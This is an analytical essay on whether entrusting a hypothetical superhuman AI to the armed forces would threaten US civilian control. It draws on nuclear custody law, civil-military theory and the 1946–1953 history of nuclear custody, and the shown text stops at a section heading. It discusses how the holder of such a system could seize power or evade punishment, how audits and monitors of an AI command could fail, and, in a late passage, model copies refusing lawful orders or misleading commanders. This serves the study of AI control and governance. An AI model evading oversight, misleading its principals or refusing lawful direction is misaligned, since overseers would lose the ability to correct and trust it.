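# Military custody of superhuman AI and civilian control of the armed forces

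## What custody, command and civilian control mean

Military custody of superhuman AI means that a state entrusts an AI system far more capable than any person to its armed forces or defence ministry. Civilian control of the armed forces is the rule that elected or lawfully appointed civilians, not officers, decide when and how the state uses armed force. No state has yet set up a command for such a system, so it is still unclear whether military custody would strengthen or endanger civilian control.

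Suppose a general runs such a command in the United States, and its AI system could take over or shut down any computer network in the country. After a disputed election, the president orders her to cut communications in three states where he says an insurrection has begun. The leaders of Congress answer that there is no insurrection and that the order is illegal. The general's lawyers disagree among themselves, and her deputy wants to wait for a court. Whoever gets their way, nobody else in the country could reverse the result by force.

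### Custody and authority to use

A decisive AI is an AI system whose holder could overcome every other armed or governing body in the state. The general's system is one, but no such system is known to exist. Physically, a decisive AI would consist of computers and a file of model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

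Custody is physical or technical possession of a weapon or an AI system. Authority to use is the legal right to order its use. Different people hold the two for American nuclear bombs. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Accountability Procedures* (2026), the wing commander at a base that stores the bombs is the "Chief Custodian" and appoints a munitions officer to keep the accounts. A signed form records each operational transfer of custody, including the one that puts a weapon aboard a combat aircraft, but signing it gives no one the right to use the bomb. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines custody as responsibility for controlling, moving and giving access to the weapons, and it names the president as the sole authority for their use. Ownership can also be separate, since the Department of Energy keeps title to some of the nuclear material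 and lends it to the military.

Locks help separate possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of launch authority, describes a launch order as a short encrypted message that includes the codes to unlock the missiles and warheads. The crews stationed beside the weapons don't have those codes until the order arrives.

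Custody matters more for model weights than for bombs, for two reasons. First, a custodian who has the weights and the computers can run the system, unless its designers have built in some equivalent of the code. Second, weights are easy to copy. Air Force auditors check the physical location of every reportable weapon and component against the official inventory, which would reveal a stolen bomb, but a similar check would not reveal a copied file because the original would still be in place.

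### The chain of command

In the United States an order to use force passes along a line that Congress wrote into law in 1986. Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* chapter, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the combatant commander, the officer in charge of all the forces assigned to a region or a function. The president may direct otherwise. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).)

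The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's principal military adviser, is outside this chain of command. The president may send orders through the chairman, and the secretary may ask the chairman to oversee the commands, but under the statute's express terms this oversight confers no command authority. In *General Milley’s 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, a memorandum from his time as chairman, General Mark Milley described himself as outside the chain of command but inside the "chain of communication".

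A president could create an AI command with little help from Congress. Donald Trump established Space Command in December 2018 with a one-page memorandum to the secretary of defense. In it, Trump asked the secretary to recommend officers for the top two posts, which require Senate confirmation, and told him to notify Congress. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the relevant section of the code, the president must notify and brief Congress within 60 days of creating a command, though this deadline does not apply in war or when war is imminent. The Senate would therefore vote on the general in the example, but neither chamber would have to vote on creating her command.

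Once in post, she would have considerable discretion. Unless the president or the secretary directs otherwise, a combatant commander may use the assigned forces as he or she "considers necessary to carry out missions assigned to the command". Congress wrote that language for ships, aircraft and troops. Without a special rule for a decisive AI, the same language would presumably cover it, and an officer would decide many of its uses without a new order from a civilian.

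### Sole authority over nuclear weapons, and the powers of Congress

Under a special rule for nuclear weapons, only the president can order their use, and he needs nobody's agreement. A Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority explains that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president proves his identity with a code on a card, and the command centre at the Pentagon turns his choice into a message for the crews. Knight-Boyle estimates that this last step takes about a minute.

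The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons has a weaker legal basis than its reputation suggests. The Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Knight-Boyle regards it as largely a policy tradition, which lawyers then justify by citing that role. She traces its first codification to NSC-30, a paper whose conclusions the National Security Council adopted in 1948. On her reading, sole authority over a decisive AI would not follow automatically from sole authority over nuclear weapons. Someone would have to claim it, as Harry Truman did for atomic weapons, and Congress could contest the claim.

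The reason for the nuclear rule may not apply to AI either. Planners built the launch system for speed because a missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. According to the same paper, critics accept this logic when an attack is under way but see no reason why a president who intends to strike first could not consult Congress. Some uses of a decisive AI, such as defence against another state's AI, might be as urgent as a missile attack, but cutting off three states after an election is not obviously that urgent.

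Congress's powers over the military work more slowly. The Constitution lets it declare war, fund the armed forces and make rules to govern them. It also oversees them through the armed services committees in both chambers. According to Risa Brooks in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, these committees call civilian and military leaders to testify and do much of their routine work in private, though their staffs are sometimes overburdened or short of expertise. Congress could bar an AI command from operating domestically or refuse to fund it, but not in the hour after the president's order. Members have introduced several bills to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons, including one that would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when war has not been declared. A comparable law for AI would need to be in force before the crisis,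 and the president's lawyers might still argue that it infringed his powers as commander in chief.

Brooks argues that civilian control is in practice mostly a process of oversight and coordination, in which civilians scrutinise what the military plans and does, and that people wrongly reduce it to obedience. An AI command could carry out every order and still fail her test if no civilian official or committee could find out what the system was able to do, or what else it was doing. Civilians would then be giving orders about something they did not understand.

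### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

Service members must obey lawful orders, and they start from the presumption that an order is lawful. Experts told ABC News that the presumption fails only for a small set of egregious orders that would constitute war crimes (Boccia, 2025, *Can military members refuse orders?*). The Manual for Courts-Martial makes a somewhat wider exception for any "patently illegal order", such as an order to commit a crime (quoted in MyMilitaryBenefits, *Refusing an illegal military order*). Anyone who refuses a less obviously illegal order takes a personal risk, because a military judge decides afterwards whether it was lawful.

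Sources differ on how firm the duty to refuse unlawful orders is. *Fact Sheet Refusing Unlawful Orders*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, finds the duty in military law and quotes the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, under which every service member must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that military law does not exactly define an unlawful order and sets no criminal penalty for failing to disobey one. Both can be right, because a soldier who carries out a criminal order can be guilty of the crime itself. A separate Lawfare article quotes the rule that obedience is no defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

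The duty to refuse unlawful orders is a live political issue. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress released a video urging service members not to obey unlawful orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to censure Kelly and reduce his retired rank, but a federal judge blocked this as unconstitutional retaliation. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, two of the three judges described Kelly's point as something the service academies teach, while the third seemed at least somewhat sympathetic to the administration (Cole 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*).

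The rule on unlawful orders would give the general in the example limited help. An order to cut communications is not a war crime on its face, and the president has given a legal basis for it. A person of ordinary sense might well be unsure whether it is lawful, and the presumption then favours obedience. Nuclear planners reduce this difficulty by having lawyers review prepared strike options against the law of armed conflict in advance. Lawyers also review new options, though more quickly. Even so, the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Lawyers could not clear a short list of options in advance for a system that can do almost anything on a network.

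### Two dangers

One danger is defiance, in which the general refuses a lawful order from the president and so takes a decision that belongs to an elected civilian. Another is unlawful obedience, in which she carries out an unconstitutional order. A civilian has then used the armed forces to break the constitution, even though every officer followed the chain of command correctly. The usual definition of civilian control addresses defiance but is much less useful against unlawful obedience, because a president who is overturning the constitution may still be the lawfully elected civilian at the top of the chain.

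A safeguard against unlawful presidential orders can make it easier for officers to defy lawful ones, and a safeguard against defiant officers can make unlawful orders easier to carry out. Suppose Congress required two senior officers to enter separate codes before the system would run. A president would then need both officers to agree to an unlawful order, but either officer could also block a lawful policy he or she disliked by doing nothing. If the president alone held the code and the system needed no human crew, no officer could block a lawful order, but no officer would be in a position to refuse an unlawful one, as the academies teach officers to do.

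People already read nuclear procedure both ways. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, has warned that nothing checks a president who orders a nuclear strike on his own. William Jackson, a former arms control official, replied in a 2021 letter to Arms Control Today, *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control*, that the military's part in carrying out a launch is itself a check. If Jackson is right, the country relies on officers being able to stall their commander in chief, and the procedure lets them do so whether or not he is acting lawfully.

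With ordinary forces, there is some chance to correct a wrong outcome. A general who defies the president commands only part of the armed forces, and if a president misuses one command, the other commands, governors and the courts can still resist. A decisive AI by definition removes that chance, so a rule that errs slightly towards one danger could make the wrong outcome permanent.

### Who could hold the system

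At least four kinds of body could have custody of a decisive AI:

- a uniformed command, such as a new combatant command under a general or an admiral
- civilian officials inside the Department of Defense, for example an office that reports to the secretary
- a separate civilian agency, as the Atomic Energy Commission was for the first years of the nuclear arsenal
- the company that built the system, which might run it for the government under contract.

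Military and civilian bodies can share responsibility for the same weapon. The Department of Defense has custody of a nuclear weapon for most of its life, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, a civilian body within the Department of Energy, designs, produces and dismantles it.

"Military custody" covers both uniformed commanders and civilian defence officials, who pose different problems. Officers are subject to courts-martial, have spent their careers under the rules on unlawful orders and usually serve under several presidents. They can therefore be expected to put up some resistance to an unconstitutional order, but they may also come to trust their own judgement over that of civilians who hold office for a shorter time. Defiance is less of a concern with a civilian official in the Pentagon, who has no troops and no comparable institution behind him, but he probably owes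 his post to the president. A president can remove a reluctant general too, but must replace him with another officer who has much the same training, whereas the civilian post could go to a political ally.

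## What theories of civil-military relations predict

Armed forces strong enough to protect a state are usually strong enough to seize it. In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, made this the basic problem of the field. A state wants a military that can do anything civilians ask but does only what they authorise. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), a retrospective on that article, he adds that the force should also be "properly sized".

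A parliament that fears its army can cut the number of regiments, but this would do little to contain a decisive AI, because a command of two hundred people who had one could still overcome everyone else. Civilian control would then depend almost entirely on whether those people obeyed. Theories of civil-military relations differ over why officers obey, so they make different predictions about such a command.

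### Huntington and the professional officer

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that officers obey because they are professionals. He called this arrangement objective civilian control. *Agency Theory*, an article published by the South African institute ACCORD, quotes his later summary. Under this arrangement, officers recognise the limits of their competence and leave the basic decisions on foreign and military policy to civilians. In return, civilians let the military run its own affairs within its area of competence. The military then stays out of politics without becoming a weaker fighting force.

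Huntington called the alternative subjective control. Under it, a particular civilian group, such as a party or a social class, makes the officer corps loyal to itself by filling the corps with people who share the group's outlook.

Objective control implies that the general who holds the AI system would obey civilians as long as they left her professional sphere alone. That sphere would be hard to define. With an armoured division, politicians decide whether to fight and officers mostly decide how. The general's system could stop an enemy convoy by disabling its radios, shutting down a city's telephones or freezing a neighbouring country's banks. Choosing among these methods is also a foreign policy decision. Civilians who honoured Huntington's bargain would therefore give up decisions they would normally want to make. The historian Richard Kohn, whom the ACCORD article quotes, raised a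 similar objection about ordinary forces, that objective control may keep soldiers out of politics but also reduces civilian control over military affairs.

Huntington's theory gives even less protection against unlawful obedience. His professional officers serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority", and after a disputed election people may disagree about which group that is.

Subjective control would make defiance unlikely and unlawful obedience more likely. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, law professor Rosa Brooks (2025) describes a recent American pattern that resembles it, though she does not use the term. In the first months of his second term, Donald Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, several other senior officers and the services' top lawyers, and replaced them with people he considered more loyal to his agenda. Brooks concludes that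 civilians are "most assuredly controlling the military". A general chosen for that kind of loyalty would probably cut off the three states when the president told her to.

Huntington's record as a forecaster is mixed. He wrote in 1957 that American security required the country to move from liberal to conservative values, but Feaver later pointed out that American society became more individualistic and extended civil rights during the Cold War. Huntington's argument is also circular, because he partly defines a professional officer as one who submits to civilians. The ACCORD article suggests a non-circular explanation, that officers submit in exchange for autonomy. On that reading, obedience depends on an incentive and could weaken if an AI system made officers less dependent on civilian goodwill.

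### Janowitz and shared civic values

In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz relied for civilian control on the values that officers share with the society they serve. He thought the line between war and peace was fading and armies were becoming more like constabularies, whose officers had to understand politics and absorb civilian values. Janowitz also warned, in Rosa Brooks's summary, that a culturally isolated military might develop institutional needs that conflicted with those of the society it was supposed to protect.

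On Janowitz's account, the general and her staff would find it hard to cut off three states full of people they regarded as fellow citizens, even if the president ordered it. This reluctance offers some protection against the military obeying unlawful orders. But officers with political views of their own may also resist a lawful policy that offends them.

The ties that Janowitz relied on have weakened in some respects. According to Rosa Brooks, the share of American adults who are veterans fell from 18 percent in 1980 to 6 percent today, and military service increasingly runs in families. She also cites research suggesting that the military has come to see itself as morally superior to civilian society and has less respect for its civilian leaders. But more women now serve, and the force is more racially diverse than the country.

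Even strong ties across the whole military might not help with an AI command, because its staff could be small. AI could shrink the staff by replacing soldiers, and the values of the wider military matter less as the staff gets smaller. A president could choose two hundred people for their personal loyalty, which he could not do with all 1.3 million active-duty service members.

### Feaver's agency theory

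Feaver objected that Huntington and Janowitz both ultimately rely on officers to submit voluntarily. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he used a model from economics to examine what civilians can do to make officers obey. Civilians are the principal, who delegates a task, and the military is the agent, who carries it out. The agent "works" by doing what the principal wants and "shirks" by doing what it prefers. Officers can shirk while staying busy, for example by exaggerating the cost of an operation they don't want to carry out.

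Feaver argues that civilians in a democracy have "the right to be wrong", so an officer who disobeys a foolish but lawful order is shirking even if her judgement is better. The military has its own preferences about policy, its autonomy and its honour. Whether it acts on them against civilian wishes depends partly on whether it expects civilians to find out and, if they do, to punish it.

Feaver lists six ways for civilians to monitor or restrain the military. An AI command would change how well each of them works:

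- Civilians can delegate less, for example by writing the operational plans and rules of engagement themselves. A general-purpose system has so many possible uses that they could not list them all.
- Civilians can reward good conduct with lighter supervision. With a decisive AI, this reward would itself be dangerous.
- Civilians can select officers carefully. This is easier in a small command, for honest presidents and dishonest ones alike.
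- Civilians can rely on "fire alarms", meaning outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who notice misconduct. A secret command with few staff has few outsiders near it.
- Civilians can send "police patrols": audits, mandatory reports and hearings. Here AI might help, because a computer system can record every instruction it receives.
- Civilians can take the authority back and give it to another agency. They would have to be sure that the command had kept no copy of the model weights.

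The punishments include more intrusive monitoring, budget cuts, early retirement and court-martial. Feaver adds a category of extralegal action, from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges.

### The model with invented numbers

A simplified version of the theory shows how AI could push the result either way. The numbers below are invented and measure nothing.

Suppose the military gains 10 from shirking and loses 20 if civilians punish it. Its expected loss from shirking is the chance that civilians detect it, times the chance that they punish what they detect, times 20. The military shirks if this expected loss is below 10.

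| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight | 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 | Complies |
| AI work too opaque to follow | 0.3 | 1.0 | 6 | Shirks |
| AI auditing of the command | 0.9 | 1.0 | 18 | Complies |
| Civilians depend on the command | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | Shirks |
| AI auditing, but civilians depend on the command | 0.9 | 0.4 | 7.2 | Shirks |

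The military complies only if the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of punishment exceeds 0.5. If civilians punish only 40 percent of what they detect, even perfect detection leaves the expected penalty at 8, and the military still shirks. At a detection rate of 0.9, they must punish at least 56 percent of detected cases. Better auditing is therefore of limited use to a government that cannot risk dismissing the people it catches.

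Honour can make up for weak supervision. Suppose guilt about shirking lowers its value to the officers by 6, whether or not anyone finds out. Shirking is then worth only 4 to them, and they comply in all five situations. Feaver allows for this by treating honour as one of the military's preferences. In his 2025 retrospective he puts more weight on it, writing that thirty years of American experience have shown the importance of norms and trust. He adds that his earlier argument was right in theory "but perhaps not in practice".

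In this model, the outcome of military custody of a decisive AI depends on what the officers would gain by shirking, what civilians can detect, whether civilians dare to punish shirking, how much the punishment would hurt the officers, and how strongly the officers feel bound to obey.

### What AI might do to detection and punishment

Risa Brooks, a political scientist who treats oversight as the core of civilian control, expects new technology to make that oversight harder. In her 2018 War on the Rocks article, *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, she argues that officers already know more about military affairs than civilians do and that AI will widen the gap. Civilian appointees would need technical training to do their jobs. Officers might be unable to explain a machine's recommendation, or might use it as an excuse for the policy they preferred, and civilians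 would struggle to tell which was happening.

She compares this with a 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. One of the program's moves was so hard to explain that Lee left the room to think about it. She suggests that a defence secretary who received equally baffling advice might ignore it or consult his own AI system. A second system could help civilians check the general's claims if it was independent of the command.

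Risa Brooks also expects the gain from shirking to rise. Officers see themselves as experts in a specialized field, and AI opens that field to technology companies and perhaps to the machines themselves. In the 1950s General Matthew Ridgway campaigned against President Eisenhower's nuclear strategy because he feared it would end the military's exclusive control over the conduct of war. Brooks can imagine future generals doing the same over AI. Her article offers a forecast and examples but no measurements, so it is better evidence for the direction of these changes than for their size.

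People can also supervise a system less carefully when it performs well. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the U.S. Army War College, warns that people who only watch displays may stop paying attention. It cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, since systems that fail more often keep their supervisors alert. A command whose AI had worked well for five years might get less scrutiny than it did when it first used the system.

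AI auditing would push the other way, though it would probably do more against defiance than against unlawful obedience. An auditor could compare the instructions in the system's records with the president's orders and find where the general departed from them. That comparison would not show whether the orders were justified, so the audit would find no departure if the general cut off the three states exactly as ordered. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, makes the related point that tracing an AI output back to its data does not morally justify it.

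Whether civilians punish the AI command for misconduct depends on whether they can do without it. *Principals with Agency* (2022) distinguishes civilians who choose to defer to officers for political advantage from those who defer out of ignorance or lack of power. The second group would be in a weaker position. A president who relied on the AI command for defence against a foreign AI might have to overlook misconduct he knew about. The American military has a similar dependence on a company, since it uses Elon Musk's Starlink satellites for some of its communications. Rosa Brooks reports that in 2023 Musk declined to provide Starlink service in Crimea, which kept Ukrainian forces from using it in a planned attack.

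### Two principals and a military that refuses punishment

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes, in a discussion of public administration, that the standard principal-agent model assumes one unified principal. The American military answers to both the president and Congress. In the example, the two disagree, so the general shirks against one of them whatever she does.

Using the same invented numbers, suppose the president would punish her for refusing an unlawful order with a probability of 0.9, while Congress and the courts would punish her for carrying it out with a probability of only 0.3, because they act more slowly and might never learn the facts. If either punishment has a severity of 20, her expected punishment is 18 for refusing and 6 for obeying, so she obeys. An audit that reported only to the president would make this imbalance worse, and one that also reported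 to Congress might correct it.

All of this assumes the military accepts punishment. Feaver wrote that civilians can punish only because the military is willing to be punished, and he doubted that his theory applied unchanged in countries where it is not. He described a coup as the ultimate form of shirking, because the agent becomes the principal. The holder of a decisive AI could refuse a dismissal or a court-martial, and by definition nobody else in the state could enforce either. The 20 in the table would then be whatever she was willing to accept.

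The ACCORD article disagrees with Feaver about such cases and argues that outsiders can punish too. The Southern African Development Community sent troops into Lesotho in 1998 after a suspected coup. The African Union revoked Mauritania's membership after a coup in 2005, but this did not reverse the coup. Foreign governments might likewise threaten a general who had seized power with an AI, since a system that can overcome everyone inside one state may still be weaker than other states. Relying on foreign governments would be a poor substitute for civilian control, and they might not act in the country's interest.

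### The always/never dilemma

Feaver's earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), deals with nuclear weapons. Leaders want these weapons always to work when they lawfully order their use and never to go off otherwise, but many measures that serve one goal harm the other. This conflict is called the always/never dilemma. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017) adds strict civilian control as a third demand. Some measures that serve this demand make the other two harder to reconcile.

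In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, a paper on nuclear command and control, Narang (2019) explains two broad ways states can settle the dilemma. If the leadership falls silent, nobody can use the weapons under assertive control (they "fail safe"), whereas under delegative control the people who hold them can still fire them (they "fail deadly"). A permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, supports assertive control, though Narang notes that it only delays a determined user.

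Narang thinks the choice is mostly about timing. Every nuclear state at some point gives its forces the ability to use the weapons, whether or not it also gives them the authority. China seems to give its forces this ability late in a war, whereas Pakistan would probably do so early in a crisis because its leaders fear India could cut their communications. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that early delegation to lower-level commanders raises the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

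For a decisive AI, assertive control would mean that the system did nothing important without a code from civilians. In the agency model this lowers the gain from shirking, since a general without the code could do little with the system against civilian wishes. Such control would suit a system that the state kept in reserve. Although a bomb deters an enemy even when locked away, an AI that defends networks is useful only while it is running. Its operators would need working access every day, so the command would resemble a nuclear force that has received the ability to fire in peacetime.

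The need for speed adds to the pressure to delegate. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, presidents gave up to seven American commanders advance authority over nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called predelegation. Feaver and Geers argue that for predelegation to work when the president is dead or out of reach, a commander must be able to send an order that looks valid to everyone below, so an unauthorised order would look valid too. They expect that some of the response to cyber attacks will have to be automatic, because even predelegation may be too slow.

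Feaver and Geers think advance permission in cyberspace will probably cover only defence, because a defender can block hostile code without knowing who sent it. Applying the same division to a decisive AI could limit the damage to civilian control. The military would have standing permission to use the AI to protect networks, but would need a code from civilians for anything that reaches into someone else's networks. This division would be hard to maintain, because the best defence against a hostile AI might be to shut down the computers it runs on. Feaver and Geers were also writing about attacks whose effects are often temporary, whereas a decisive AI might cause irreversible damage.

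### Coercion outside the armed forces

These theories treat the military as the main institution that could overpower a democracy. Rosa Brooks argues in her Daedalus essay that this is no longer true. Private groups and individuals can now do damage that once required an army, for example through cyberattacks. In 2021, one ransomware attack shut plants that supplied a fifth of American meat, and another, on the Colonial Pipeline, caused fuel shortages in much of the eastern United States.

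Brooks's most relevant example is the Department of Government Efficiency, a small team under Musk that took control of payroll, personnel and data systems at almost every federal agency in early 2025. Within weeks it had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or cancelled billions of dollars in spending. She writes that effective internal opposition largely disappeared "without a shot fired".

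If Brooks is right, keeping a decisive AI away from the generals would not by itself protect a democracy, because a civilian office with the same system could coerce the country just as well. There is also the danger that the military will obey unlawful orders. Brooks writes that if Trump carries out threats to use the military against protesters, the United States may show once again that civilian control does not guarantee democracy.

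Her examples show how much of a modern state depends on a few networks, and so why a system that controlled all of them might be decisive. But they do not show that computer access can replace armed force. Musk's team got into the systems because the president let it in, and lawsuits over its actions were still pending when she wrote. The ransomware attacks ended within days or weeks.

### When the agent is a machine

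Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver wrote about people. One could object that their theories fail once an AI system does most of the command's work, because a machine has no career to protect and takes no pride in an officer's honour.

The objection is strongest against Feaver's account of punishment. A general can lose her rank, pension or freedom, but a model has none of these. If the agent loses nothing when punished, the expected penalty for shirking is zero however likely detection is, and Feaver's calculation no longer explains obedience. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* points out that AI systems lack intention, yet their outputs can depart from what the principal wants because of biased training data, modelling errors or badly defined goals. Civilians could therefore suffer the effects of shirking even if no one decided to shirk.

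Detection would still matter because civilians who catch a faulty system can correct it or switch it off, even if that prospect does not deter it. But they would have to catch it before it did anything irreversible. Punishment after the fact, which civilians partly rely on to control human officers, would come too late.

People would also remain in the chain. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article, argues that automation usually creates new human work around the machine. It cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. He wrote that military software becomes reliable only when people repair it in the field, and that programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to do so. The operators and engineers who do this work can still fear a court-martial. The argument would weaken if AI systems took over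 their own maintenance. The article's joking prediction that war at machine speed will always be ten years away has also dated. By early 2026 the Pentagon was planning to put commercial language models on its classified networks, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

Putting people and machines in the same command adds a link to the chain of delegation. Voters delegate to the government, the government delegates to the military, and the military would delegate to the AI system. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the INSS article (2026), AI systems already determine "which data are viable and valuable" and present commanders with options. A general misled by the system might therefore obey every order and still mislead the president, and dismissing her would not solve the problem.

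Professionalism and socialisation have a closer counterpart in AI than punishment does. Some principal-agent theorists would rather align the agent's preferences with the principal's than monitor the agent, and training an AI model is an attempt at such alignment. Developers can test a model more thoroughly before anyone relies on it than an army can test a cadet. But whoever controls the training chooses the model's values, and may change them later without waiting for a new generation of officers.

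Copies of a model also vary less than officers do. Among two hundred officers, a few might refuse to cut off three states, and a few might refuse a lawful order. Two hundred copies of the same model, given the same instructions, would tend to respond alike. If the model refused a president's lawful order, he could be unable to use any part of the command. If a president had the model retrained to accept any order, probably no copy would object.

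## Archival record: how US nuclear weapons passed from civilian to military custody

No state has yet had to decide who should hold a decisive AI, but the United States once faced a similar question about the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress gave the bombs to a civilian agency. By 1961 the armed forces held about nine-tenths of a far larger stockpile, and in 1967 they received the rest. The most detailed account is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978), which Pentagon staff compiled from their own files. Censors have blacked out many of its figures, but *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) gives yearly totals for the weapons in civilian and military custody up to 1959.

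### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Army had run the wartime project that built the bomb. After the war Congress rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board of a new atomic agency and run its daily operations. It instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the Atomic Energy Commission. Five full-time civilian commissioners were to develop, manufacture and keep the weapons. Supporters hoped that scientists would cooperate more readily with civilians. Some also feared, as the lawyer Byron Miller wrote in 1948, that armed forces with "essentially authoritarian training" would not respond well enough to the public will.

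The Act set up a committee through which the armed forces could advise the Commission and monitor its military work. It also let the president end civilian custody, because he could "from time to time" direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces for any use he thought necessary to national defence. Congress kept this clause when it rewrote the Act in 1954, and presidents used it for the later transfers without needing a vote in Congress.

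Custody of nuclear weapons mattered little at first because the United States had so few. When officials briefed President Truman in April 1947, he was shocked to learn that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. Alex Wellerstein (2012) estimates in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would then have taken weeks to launch.

### The meeting of 21 July 1948

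The armed services began asking for custody of the bombs almost as soon as they had lost it. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, answered that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In the spring of 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's atomic weapons organisation, drafted a broader argument about command. He wrote that authority should run "straight and clean" from the commander in chief to the units that would fight. He warned that if two masters controlled one function, a misunderstanding about who was supposed to act could mean that nobody did.

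On 24 June the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the bombs stayed in the United States. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, then took the case for military custody to the president. He gave four reasons:

- Divided responsibility could cause confusion or delay in a surprise attack.
- The crews who would use the bomb had to inspect and handle it regularly, or they would neither know its defects nor trust it.
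- The military could store the bombs where its aircraft could reach them quickly.
- Its experience with the weapons would help the people who designed them.

David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, began dictating his notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), as soon as he returned to his office. By his account, the meeting lasted fifteen minutes. He gave Truman a letter with the technical objections but told him that they did not settle the matter. He said it was a question of broad policy, which Truman had to decide as "Chief Magistrate" and not only as commander of the armed forces. The law already allowed Truman to transfer the weapons in an emergency.

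The military's rebuttal went badly. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the services to salesmen who hear customers' complaints and help the manufacturer improve the goods. He also mentioned a Los Alamos scientist who did not think the country should use the bomb at all. Truman answered, according to Lilienthal's record quoted in Wellerstein (2025), "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Truman said it killed women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

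Lilienthal was on the winning side and clearly enjoyed his opponents' failure, so his picture of them may be unfair. A shorter record, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), probably comes from Forrestal's diary and leaves out Symington's salesmen. In both accounts, Truman treated the bomb as more than another weapon. In the shorter one, he also said that the use of the bomb was his responsibility and that he intended to keep it.

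Truman refused the request two days later. He had probably made up his mind before the meeting. On 30 June he had told his counsel, Clark Clifford, that he would oppose such a transfer as long as he was in the White House. On 15 July he had told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. His formal reasons included public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, and the state of the world. In private, according to Forrestal's diary, he also cited the coming election and said they could reconsider the question afterwards.

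Truman also had a recent reason to doubt the services' obedience. In May he had reprimanded each of the Joint Chiefs in writing because Forrestal could not get them to follow his instructions. James Webb, the budget director, witnessed this and told Lilienthal that it was a "terrible prospect" to hand atomic bombs to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services".

These worries all concern the military defying the president. Civilian custody offered much less protection against a president who gave an unlawful order. He could direct the Commission to hand over the weapons whenever he chose, and the Act gave the commissioners no right to refuse.

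### From parts to complete weapons, 1950–1953

The bombs of this period came in two parts and could not produce a nuclear explosion until someone inserted a capsule of nuclear material. The custodian could keep the capsule in another building or on another continent. Wainstein and colleagues regard this design as the key to how the dispute ended, because it let officials settle the question one part at a time.

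By 1950 soldiers were already doing most of the custodial work. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the Atomic Energy Commission had eleven people and the military about 500. The soldiers guarded, inspected and repaired the weapons under the Commission's supervision, and the Commission had neither the staff nor a plan to replace the soldiers.

In June 1950 Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 sets of non-nuclear parts for training. After the Korean War began, he let the military station more sets near its bombers. By the end of July there were 89 in Britain, and 15 went to the aircraft carrier Coral Sea in August. The nuclear capsules stayed in the United States in the Commission's custody, ready to follow by fast aircraft.

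On 6 April 1951 Truman authorised the transfer of nine complete bombs, which later went to Guam. He made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for their custody. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, telephoned the White House when he heard of the military's request, but Truman had already decided. A Commission paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), which a White House aide sent to the national security adviser, records that Dean called the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve".

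In September 1952 Truman agreed that the Department of Defense should have custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. He set no upper limit on the number inside. On 20 June 1953 President Eisenhower authorised the military to receive one capsule for each set of parts it had already deployed to places where no foreign government had to consent, in practice Guam and aircraft carriers.

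### High-yield weapons and emergency transfer, 1954–1960

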